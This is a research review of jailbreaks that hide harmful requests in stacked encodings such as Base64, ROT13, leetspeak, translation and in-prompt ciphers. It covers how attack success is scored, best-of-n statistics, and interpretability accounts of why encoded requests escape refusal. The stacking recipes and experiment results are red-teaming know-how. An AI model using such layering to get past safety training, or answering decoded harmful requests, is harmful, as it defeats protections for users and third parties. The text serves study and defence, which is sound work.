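# Stacked encodings and jailbreaks: whether layers add up, and how the effect depends on model capability

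## Encoded requests and how attacks with them are scored

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. During pretraining, it learns languages, facts and programming from a large and varied body of text, along with incidental skills such as reading Morse code. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. This training uses the preferences of human raters and sometimes feedback from other AI systems. The trained model usually responds to a harmful request with a refusal, a short statement that it will not help. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes refusal as a mechanism in which the model identifies a request as harmful and then declines to carry it out. Attackers disguise requests to prevent the model from identifying them as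 harmful.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who wants an answer to a forbidden prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack is black-box if the attacker can only send text and read the replies, without seeing the model's weights. Researchers differ slightly on what else they allow. *Jailbroken* does not let the attacker change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or earlier turns of the conversation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker only a single prompt. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) also calls its attack black-box, but the attack uses both the system prompt and a prepared conversation history.

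One way to modify P is to encode it. The attacker hopes that the model can still read the text but that its safety training will not make it refuse, because that training covers fewer kinds of input than the model's abilities do. This hypothesis is called mismatched generalization. An attacker can also apply several encodings in a row. Does adding encodings make the attack succeed more often? Is a more capable model, which decodes better, more vulnerable or less?

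### Families of transforms

An obfuscation transform is a rule that rewrites text so that it looks different but a reader can still understand it or recover the original. Most transforms in the jailbreak literature fall into five families, shown here on one harmless word.

| Family | What the rule does | "bread" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings | Rewrites characters in a public technical format, such as Base64 or Morse code | YnJlYWQ= (Base64) |
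| Letter ciphers | Replaces each letter by another at a fixed distance in the alphabet: 13 places in ROT13, often 3 in a Caesar cipher | oernq (ROT13) |
| Translation | Moves the text into another human language | Brot (German) |
| Character perturbation | Swaps some characters for digits (leetspeak) or for look-alike letters from other scripts | br34d (leetspeak) |
| Ciphers taught within the prompt | Uses an invented code, with its key and worked examples in the prompt | 14 70 25 61 09 |

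The families of encoding make different demands on a model. Base64 and ROT13 work only if the model learned them in pretraining. Leetspeak leaves the text partly legible, and translation changes the words but keeps the meaning. The model must learn an invented code on the spot, so an experimenter can set the difficulty. Huang and colleagues do so by varying dispersion, the number of letters that do not stand for themselves, from 0 (plain English) to 26 (every letter changed). They also vary what the letters turn into, because codes that map letters to numbers are harder for models than codes that map letters to other letters.

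Some common transforms are not in the table. The library of 20 transforms in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) also includes reversing the order of words, repeating vowels and wrapping the text in a data format such as JSON.

### Stacking as composition

Huang treats each transform as a function f that takes a string and returns a string, and requires that an inverse f⁻¹ exist, so that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for any text s, give or take small losses such as capitalisation. Stacking is then ordinary composition of functions. With three transforms,

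g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))),

and decoding removes the layers from the outside in:

g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t))).

Stack depth is the number of layers. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which builds attacks from a pool of eight ciphers, calls this number cipher length.

Take the sentence "Feed the cat at noon", with leetspeak as f₁ (e becomes 3, a becomes 4, o becomes 0) and ROT13 as f₂:

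- Original: Feed the cat at noon
- After leetspeak: F33d th3 c4t 4t n00n
- After ROT13: S33q gu3 p4g 4g a00a

ROT13 is its own inverse, so applying it again restores the middle line, and turning the digits back into letters then restores the first. Doing these steps in the wrong order produces garbage, even if each is done correctly. A decoder that starts with the digits gets "Seeq gue pag ag aooa", which ROT13 turns into "Frrd thr cnt nt nbbn". To decode a stack, a model therefore has to know every layer, know or infer their order, and carry out each step correctly, since an error in an outer layer passes into all the inner ones.

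### Attack success rate and recovery rate

Researchers usually run an attack over a fixed list of harmful requests. *HarmBench*, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of which are text-only. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 alongside their automated attack, contains 520 harmful prompts, and many stacking experiments use all or some of them.

The attack success rate is the share of requests on such a list for which the model gives a response judged harmful and on topic. For a list D, a jailbreak J that rewrites each request x, and a judge that labels the responses, Huang writes it as

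ASR = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[judge(x, model(J(x))) = "unsafe"],

where the sum runs over every x in D and the bracket counts 1 when the judge says "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another language model, sometimes with people checking its verdicts.

The recovery rate is the share of disguised requests that the model decodes correctly, whether or not it then answers them. An experimenter can measure it by asking the model to restate the hidden text and comparing the result with the original. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, first required an exact match, but this rejected genuine decodings that were a character or two off. This method does not work on guard models, the separate classifiers that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones, because their fixed format produces only a verdict. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread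 or Unenforced?*, instead tested how well the general-purpose model underneath each guard could decode the same text.

The recovery rate and the attack success rate can change in opposite directions. In a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Nguyen and colleagues found that as they increased the number of stacked ciphers from one to six, recovery fell steadily, while attack success rose and then fell.

### Why two labels are not enough

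A model can realistically either help with a plain harmful request or refuse it, so a two-way score covers both outcomes. When the request is encoded, the model may also fail to understand it. If the model therefore neither answers nor refuses, its response is a comprehension failure.

Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined to engage with the harmful content, and as compliance if it did not decline and was both harmful and on topic. They labelled everything else "unclear", including comprehension failures and off-topic replies. Huang and colleagues divide failed attacks more finely, into canned refusals, incoherent text, and terse replies that mostly repeat the input and ask how to help. They treat only the refusals as a sign that safety training worked, and the other two as signs of poor model performance.

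Labeling unclear responses separately changes the results a great deal. When Wei and colleagues gave 32 harmful prompts in ROT13 to Claude v1.3, it complied with one, refused two and gave unclear responses to 29. A two-way score would count 97% of these responses as safe, though the model refused only 6% of the prompts. For GPT-4, the counts were five, seven and 20. Its attack success rate was only 16%, but among its twelve clear responses, compliance was nearly as common as refusal. Twelve responses are too few to support a precise rate, but counting unclear responses as safe clearly overstates how often a model refuses. This matters when comparing models of different capability. If a later model reads ROT13 perfectly but is just as inclined to refuse what it understands, its attack success rate will rise, and a two-way score will make it look less safe even though only its ability to read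 ROT13 has changed.

Current benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems (those whose weights anyone can download) and found that three gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the undisguised requests. The possible reasons they list include failure to interpret the transformed prompts, genuine robustness, and errors by the automated judge.

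Automated judges can misscore responses that merely echo an encoded request. Models often repeat the ciphertext, or decode the request and stop there. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge that checks for refusals scores such an echo as a refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences against encoded attacks on models that also take images, describes the opposite error, in which a judge that checks for harm scores a restated harmful request as a harmful answer. The study addressed this by adding a clause about echoes to the judges' instructions.

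Even with three labels, a model that cannot read a prompt can still be scored as refusing it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues sent the small open model Mistral-7B prompts written in Unicode's bold mathematical letters. It refused all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless ones, and a separate test showed that it could decode none of them. Under the three-way rule, all 200 responses count as refusals. Only the recovery rate and the results on harmless prompts show that the model could not read what it was refusing.

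### Repeated attempts

An attacker need not stop after one failure. In a best-of-n attack the attacker makes n varied attempts at the same request and counts it as broken if any one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 72% in 25 attempts and more than 99% in 100. Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts (n) are therefore not comparable, and a reported rate of 80% at n = 25 may come from an encoding that rarely works on a single attempt.

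The formula overstates the attacker's success, though, because real attempts are correlated, partly because requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests on a list have p = 0.10 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.05, but 25 attempts now break only 46% of the list, and no number of attempts will break more than half. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They show that the spread of p governs how fast success grows with n, and that it can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that scrambles characters did worse than a rival method at one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

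Attempts on the same request can also share their luck. An attacker might write N differently disguised versions of a request and collect M responses to each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives the success rate for this case as the average over requests of

1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ,

where p now belongs to one particular version of one particular request. A version that has failed ten times probably has a low p and will probably fail again, so ten more responses to it are worth less than ten new versions with one response each. How much less depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. The study that introduced the method, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), took text prompts that had succeeded once and sent them again 100 times. At temperature 1 they worked on about 30% of the repeats. At temperature 0 most prompts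 either kept working or kept failing.

In the extreme case, repeated attempts are effectively copies of a single attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Depth, Not Breadth*, that one of their own experiments had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. They reran everything at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct responses before trusting any best-of-n figure.

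### Three senses of "compounding"

The claim that stacked disguises compound can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest sense in which layers add up is a higher success rate per attempt, meaning that a stack of two transformations succeeds more often than either one alone. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this as their test of validity in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, where they try all 132 ordered pairs of twelve prompt transformations. They also require both transformations to survive in the final prompt, because if the second erases the first, the pair amounts to a single transformation.

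Stacking might instead let an attack succeed on more requests by providing more disguises to try. With 20 transforms, an attacker has 20 single disguises but 6,840 ordered stacks of three different transforms, and thousands remain after discarding the orders that make no sense. If different stacks succeed on different requests, a best-of-n attack benefits from the variety even if no stack is stronger than a single transform. Huang's results fit this explanation, because a randomly chosen composition rarely worked on the first try and the high success rates came from trying 25 compositions.

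The last sense is combining an encoding with another kind of trick, such as a fictional frame or an instruction that discourages the usual wording of a refusal. Only the encoding hides the text, while the other parts push the model towards answering. Wei and colleagues built their strongest attacks this way around a single Base64 layer, so those attacks have a stack depth of one regardless of how many other parts they include.

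Published attacks often combine several layers of encoding, a fictional framing and repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues encrypt a request with several ciphers, place the result in a fictional scenario with decoding instructions, and keep trying new cipher combinations until one works or the budget runs out. A high overall success rate could come from any of these factors, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

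## Why an encoded request may escape refusal

A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English sometimes answers the same request when it is written in Base64 or an invented cipher. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first, mismatched generalization, is that safety training did not cover encoded text, so the model never learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. The second, computational overload, is that decoding uses capacity the model also needs to recognize harm. The third, late recognition, is that the model recognizes the harm only after it has determined whether to refuse.

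These explanations concern training data, computation and timing, so more than one can be true of the same model. But they imply different results as models get better at decoding. If encoded requests escape refusal because decoding overloads the model, better decoding should leave it more capacity and lead it to refuse more of the requests it decodes. If the cause is a gap in safety training, the model will decode more requests that it has not learned to refuse.

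### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues attribute the gap in safety training to its data, which is much smaller and less varied than pretraining data. They think that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 probably picked up Base64 during pretraining and learned to follow instructions written in it, but that their safety training included no inputs as unnatural as this. They had no access to either model's training data, so their evidence is indirect.

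They contrast this with competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal is unlikely to come after a cheerful opening. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful prompts under an attack of this kind, but with only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. The harmful request is in plain view and the model has learned to refuse requests like it, but another goal outweighs the refusal. Under mismatched generalization, the request never triggers the model's tendency to refuse.

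The Base64 results suggest that this gap in safety training is partial. GPT-4 answered 34% of the Base64 requests and refused the rest. If its safety training had not carried over to Base64 at all, it should have answered nearly every request it could read. The attack also asked for the answer in Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9%, compared with 3% of undisguised requests. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of a model's answer help determine whether it refuses, and that encoding those words makes refusal less likely. Attacks based on competing objectives also exploit this dependence on opening words, so even a single layer of Base64 may exploit both competing objectives and the gap in safety training.

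Wei and colleagues argue that scale will fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives are built into the training method. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 is based, had a training objective that penalised it for drifting from its pretrained behaviour, even during safety training. Mismatched generalization can persist because nothing guarantees that refusals will extend to new kinds of input as fast as abilities do. Each cipher that a larger model learns to read is another kind of input for safety training to cover, and ciphers can be combined. Wei and colleagues saw an early case with Base64, which GPT-4 could follow but GPT-3.5 could not. They say that scale may widen the gap between abilities and refusals if developers do not extend safety training to match. A larger model might also generalise its refusals better, which would shrink the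 gap.

They therefore propose safety-capability parity, which means that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, and human labellers may also miss harm in text they cannot easily read. Matching the model's reading ability is probably not enough, though. GPT-4 could read the Base64 requests it answered, and a guard with the same abilities could have the same gap in its training.

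### Computational overload

Huang and colleagues propose a different explanation for why ciphers taught in the prompt succeed. A model conversing in such a cipher has to translate in both directions, compose an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once. As the cipher gets harder, translation uses more of the model's limited computation, so the model does its other tasks worse, including judging harm.

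Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku by raising dispersion, the number of letters that the code changes. As dispersion rose, refusals fell towards zero, incoherent and unhelpful responses became more common, and attack success rose and then fell. The models also got worse at harmless work. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell steadily as the questions were put into harder codes of the same kinds.

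These results fit overload but do not establish it. For an attack to succeed, the model must fail to recognise the harm but still be able to write a useful answer. The MMLU scores show a general decline, but they do not show that safety judgement fails first. The decline may not reflect competition for capacity, since a model that mistranslates a question will often get it wrong however much capacity it has left. Mismatched generalization also predicts that refusals will fall as dispersion rises, because a code that alters more letters is both harder to read and less like anything in the safety training data.

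The explanations lead to different predictions when the same cipher is used on different models. Overload depends on how hard the cipher is for a particular model. A cipher that takes up all of a small model's capacity may leave a larger one with enough to judge harm, so refusals should return as models improve, and attackers would have to use harder ciphers. A gap in safety training would remain even if the model decoded the request easily.

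### Late recognition

A transformer, the type of network these models use, processes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token (a word or word fragment) and adds to their values. These numbers are the model's activations, and the running total passed from layer to layer is the residual stream. If the layers that trigger refusal come before the layers that finish decoding, the request's harmful meaning may appear in the activations too late to trigger refusal.

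This is possible only if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they are, identifying one activation pattern for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

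"Late" can also mean that a model shows no sign of recognising harm while it reads the prompt, but shows one while it writes the answer. In either sense, late recognition describes where the process fails but not why. Decoding might finish late because it takes a lot of work, which would fit the overload explanation. Or safety training might have tied refusal to early signals that only plain text produces, which would be a form of mismatched generalization.

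### Probes and interventions

To look for a harm signal, researchers often compare a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

This difference, r, is a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activation x lies along r, the more it resembles the activations of the harmful examples. A probe is any simple classifier that detects such a signal in the activations, whether it uses r or learns its own weights.

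A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. With r̂ as the same direction scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation or add more of it:

remove: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)  add: x′ = x + αr̂,

where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Another intervention is activation interchange, in which the researcher copies the activation of one component from a harmful prompt into a run on a matched harmless prompt, or the reverse, and measures what changes.

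Even with plain text, a model can hold the information that a prompt is harmful without using it to refuse. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their layers to save computation, a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts that registered as dangerous at layer 20 still led to a harmful answer. In some cases, whether the model refused depended on whether it ran or skipped one later layer.

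Encoded text makes probes harder to interpret, because a missing signal may only mean that the model cannot read the text. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), probes did no better than chance on enciphered text until the model had learned the cipher. A probe may also detect a surface feature of the ciphertext rather than its meaning. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* checked for this by testing its probe on text that the model could not possibly decode. A standard statistical test had suggested that the probe worked on fourteen encodings, but after this check the researchers trusted it on only two. They withdrew the conclusions they had hoped to draw about whether encoding damages the model's representation of harm or only the step from that representation to refusal. Refusal rates cannot distinguish between these problems, which need different remedies. A damaged representation calls for more or better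 safety data, while a sound one means that the later step needs repair.

### A cipher inside three small models

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports the most direct measurements on enciphered requests. The study covers three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B received harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B received questions about politically sensitive topics in China. Each set had 120 prompts, each paired with a harmless or less sensitive prompt of similar structure.

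Frank first traced how the models turn detection into refusal when a request is in plain text. In each model, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the middle layers appeared to act as a trigger, which Frank calls a gate. Heads in later layers then strengthened the signal. When Frank disabled the gate, most of the later heads tested contributed less.

Frank then taught the models a letter-substitution cipher within the prompt and measured the detection signal again.

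| Model | Layer measured | Plain text | Cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 65.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

Zero on this scale does not mean "harmless", so these percentages do not measure how much of the model's recognition of harm is lost. In Qwen3-8B the less sensitive prompts averaged 110.5, so the cipher pushed the score far below that of ordinary harmless text. Some of that drop probably comes from the input's strange form rather than its content.

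The gate also lost most of its influence under the cipher. Swapping its activation with that of the matched prompt had about 99% less effect in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and 70% less in Qwen3-8B. This fits an early failure in which the gate receives no usable signal and the later heads have little to strengthen.

The evidence for late recognition comes mainly from Phi-4-mini. Its gate is in layer 13, where enciphered harmful requests looked like harmless ones, but in layers 24 to 29 their score rose above the harmless level. Frank then copied the gate's activation from a plain-text harmful request into the run on the enciphered prompt. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 responses, compared with none without the copy. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked when it received the early signal. But the copied activation might cause a refusal whatever the ciphertext meant, so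 the result does not show that the model had understood the request.

Frank does not settle whether the late rise reflects the recovered meaning or some by-product of processing a cipher. The models' behaviour is a reason for caution, because they mostly tried to decode enciphered prompts or treated them as puzzles. Most of these responses were not successful jailbreaks, and a model may fail to refuse only because it has not decoded the text. The same copying experiment produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but the automated check had found only nine refusals among its 120 plain-text responses, so there was little refusal to restore.

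### When a model registers harm as it answers

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether models recognize harm late, during the response. They measured harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three successful attacks: a role-play persona, a reworded request and a request hidden in program code. The persona suppressed only the refusal signal, and rewording suppressed only the harm signal. The code suppressed both, so the measurements were much like those for a harmless prompt.

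This difference fits Wei and colleagues' distinction between the two failures. The model registers the harm under the persona but something else outweighs refusal, as competing objectives would predict, whereas the code removes the usual grounds for refusal from the start. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found a pattern closer to the persona's in two Llama models, using attacks that mostly leave the request in readable language. Harm signals in the middle layers persisted through successful attacks, while certain attention heads in earlier layers became less active. Intervening on eight of those heads raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to over 95%.

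Once the models began to answer the request hidden in code, the harm signal returned, though more weakly than under the other two attacks. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its response. But the model is by then also processing its own harmful words, so the signal may come from those words rather than from a belated understanding of the request. Program code also disguises a request differently from a cipher, so a study of Base64 or stacked ciphers would need to repeat the measurement.

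### Translated requests

Translation is a useful comparison because a model can learn to read another language directly, without decoding it letter by letter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the refusal direction found in English raised compliance in every language. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, compliance in Yoruba rose from 57% to 87%. So the languages appear to share one refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues trace the failures to refuse to an earlier step, where harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English often produce similar activations and so give that mechanism a weak signal.

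In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with languages that have much less training text. Ivanova measured the separation between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

| Language | Compliance | Separation | Compliance after adding the English refusal direction |
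|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Adding the missing signal restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik, so a weak signal may not be the whole problem in those two languages. Refusal directions that Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on any language.

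Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, distinguish two ways a translated request can escape refusal. They trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes usually distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, even where the models often failed to refuse. The models represented the harm, but this did not move their activations far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy fell towards chance in the late layers, which suggests that the representation of harm had itself broken down.

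Mismatched generalization explains the first pattern well, since the model represents the harm but its training has not firmly connected that representation to refusal. Overload explains it less well, because it should weaken the recognition of harm itself. Late recognition explains neither pattern well, because the differences between languages were in place by the middle of the network and later layers did not make up for them. That result may not extend to ciphers, which require the model to work out the words before it can interpret them.

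The compliance figures in all of this work need to be read with care, because they may include misunderstood requests. Ifebi and colleagues count any coherent response that is not a refusal as a success, and Ivanova counts any non-refusal as compliance. When a request is in a language that the model reads poorly, some of these responses may show only that the model failed to understand it.

### A two-factor model

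A simple calculation shows how decoding ability and safety training could combine as layers accumulate. If an attack can succeed only when the model decodes the request, then

success at depth k = recovery rate at depth k × compliance among decoded requests at depth k.

The recovery rate limits how often an encoded attack can succeed. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), no model tested could decode ROT13, so the ROT13 attack had no effect. In principle, the second factor can change while the recovery rate stays the same. The same study pruned (deleted) weights that contribute to harmful responses. In two Qwen models, the share of Base64 requests that drew a harmful response fell from 20.9% to 2.0% and from 17.8% to 3.1%.

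The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose the probability that a model complies with a request it has decoded is 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.50 at depths one to five, because deeper stacks look less and less like safety training data. Suppose also that the model decodes each layer correctly with the same probability q, independently of the other layers, so it recovers the request at depth k with probability qᵏ.

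| Depth | Compliance if decoded | Success, q = 0.80 | Success, q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Success peaks at 0.23 with three layers for the weaker decoder and at 0.46 with four layers for the stronger one. Adding a layer multiplies recovery by q, so it helps the attacker only if it multiplies compliance by more than 1/q. Going from three layers to four multiplies compliance by 1.11, which is more than the 1.02 needed for the stronger decoder but less than the 1.25 needed for the weaker one.

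If safety training generalizes fully and compliance stays at 0.05 at every depth, the attack's success rate against the stronger decoder is at most 0.05. The largest gap between the stronger and weaker decoders, at five layers, is about three percentage points. Better decoding adds almost no risk in this case, and is dangerous only when the model also fails to refuse what it has decoded.

Overload would change the table in another way, because compliance would depend on how hard decoding is for each model. Suppose the stronger decoder can handle one more layer than the weaker one before its judgement suffers. Its compliance rates would then be 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50. The attack's success rate against it at three layers would be 0.28 instead of 0.42, and would peak at about 0.45 at five or more layers. The stronger model would be safer against shallow stacks but still vulnerable to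 deep ones.

Real models will depart from these assumptions. Some layers are much harder than others, an error in one layer can make the next unreadable, and a model can sometimes guess a request from fragments. Nguyen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered only about half of the requests under six ciphers. If the layers were equally hard and independent, that would correspond to q ≈ 0.89.

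### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of the useful tests change one factor and hold the others constant. The predictions below assume that the experimenter measures recovery separately and counts refusals only among requests that the model decoded.

| Test | Mismatched generalization | Computational overload | Late recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add encoded examples to safety training without improving decoding | Refusals return | Little change | Refusals return if training creates a later check |
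| Pair a plain harmful request with a demanding, harmless task | Little change, unless the pairing itself is unfamiliar | Refusals fall | Little change |
| Give the same cipher to a model that decodes it more easily | Little change | Refusals return | Refusals return if decoding now finishes in time |
| Track the harm signal through the layers | Present but not linked to refusal, or absent | Weaker for harder ciphers | Weak at first, strong after the decision |

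The last test is the weakest of the four, because mismatched generalization is compatible with more than one result. Safety training might teach a model to recognise harm, or only to refuse harm it already recognises, and these would look different inside the network.

Other experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations. If a model writes out the decoded request before deciding how to respond, all three predict more refusals, because the request is now in a form that safety training covers, the model has finished decoding, and the harm is visible before the answer begins. All three are also consistent with attack success rising and then falling as layers are added, since a model that cannot decode a stack cannot answer the request inside it. Such a curve shows how many layers work best, but explaining it requires measuring separately what the model decoded and what it then refused.

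## Experiments that stack one encoding on another

To test stacking directly, an experimenter has to send a model the same harmful requests under each encoding alone and under the encodings combined, give every version the same number of attempts, and record how often the model decodes each one. Published experiments usually meet only some of these conditions. The most detailed ones cover models from 2024 and 2025.

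### A second cipher over the first

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested four 2024 models on 50 AdvBench requests. They first used single ciphers, including word substitution, and then applied a second cipher to the word-substituted text, an attack they call LACE. Word substitution replaces some words with unrelated ones and gives the model a list of what each stands for. For example, "Feed the cat at noon" might become "Paint the lamp at noon", with a list that pairs "paint" with "feed" and "lamp" with "cat".

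The second cipher was one of four: ROT13, replacing each letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, turning letters into grid coordinates, or reversing the letters in each word. It could cover the sentence, the word list or both, giving twelve layered versions. Each request also included a priming sentence asking for particular features in the answer. The plain-text column below shows how often a request with its priming sentence succeeded without any cipher.

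| Model | Plain text: success | Word substitution: decoded | Word substitution: success | Best layered version: decoded | Best layered version: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

Only GPT-4o still decoded requests with any consistency once there were two layers. The other three models decoded at most 8% of requests in any layered version, and all 36 of their layered results were worse than word substitution alone.

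Even on GPT-4o, the benefit depended on the second cipher. When it was ROT13 or word reversal, GPT-4o decoded 50–92% of requests, and the attacks succeeded on 60–78%. When it was the keyboard or grid cipher, GPT-4o decoded at most 26%, and success ranged from 8% to 42%. Seven of the twelve versions beat the 40% that GPT-4o's best single ciphers reached, one by a single request. The 78% is probably slightly too high because it is the best of twelve results, but it is unlikely to be a fluke, since the other ROT13 and word-reversal versions also did well.

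GPT-4o was slightly worse at decoding the stacked requests, so better decoding cannot explain the gain. Dividing the attack success rate by the decoding rate gives a rough rate of compliance among decoded requests, which was 41% for word substitution, 43% for word reversal and 85% for the two together.

This division assumes that an attack can succeed only if the model decodes the request, which was not always true here. When ROT13 covered only the word list, GPT-4o decoded 54% of the requests, but the attack succeeded on 70%. In the layered version that succeeded on 46% of requests, Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of them. Handa and colleagues read some of the responses and found that models often reconstruct part of a sentence and infer the rest. The judge also labelled responses only as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some harmful responses as successes even though they did not answer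 the hidden request.

A later experiment on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also found a large benefit from a second cipher. *RoguePrompt* (Tafreshian, 2026) combined two ciphers with a third transformation and counted a request as broken if any of three attempts succeeded. Removing either cipher cut the average success rate from 70% to about 22%. But Tafreshian designed the rest of the prompt for the full combination and did not adjust it for the shorter versions.

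Researchers chose these combinations by hand, and arbitrary pairs do much worse. Bugnot and colleagues tried 132 pairs, and only 5–14% of them (roughly 7 to 18 pairs), depending on the model, kept both transformations intact and worked better than either one alone. In most of the others, one transformation interfered with the other or cancelled it. Pairs that worked on one model often failed on another.

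### Stronger attacks or more varied ones

Huang's string-composition experiment is relevant to whether stacking strengthens an attack or only gives the attacker more encodings to try. It used the library of 20 transforms, 320 HarmBench requests and five models from 2024. To teach the model each composition, the prompt included a harmless example worked through step by step.

A single random composition rarely worked. With 25 compositions per request, at least one succeeded on 83.8% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88.1% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

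If all requests were equally hard, the best-of-n formula would give totals of 83.8% and 91.2% from success rates of only about 7% and 9% per attempt. The true average rates must be somewhat higher because requests differ in difficulty.

Huang also tried each of the 20 transforms once on every request, without stacking. The share of requests on which at least one transform succeeded was comparable to the share on which at least one of 25 random compositions did. On every model, this share was well above the success rate of the best single transform, so different transforms succeeded on different requests. Huang concludes that a random composition is, on average, about as effective as a single transform. Stacking therefore seems to have helped more by adding variety than by making each attempt more effective.

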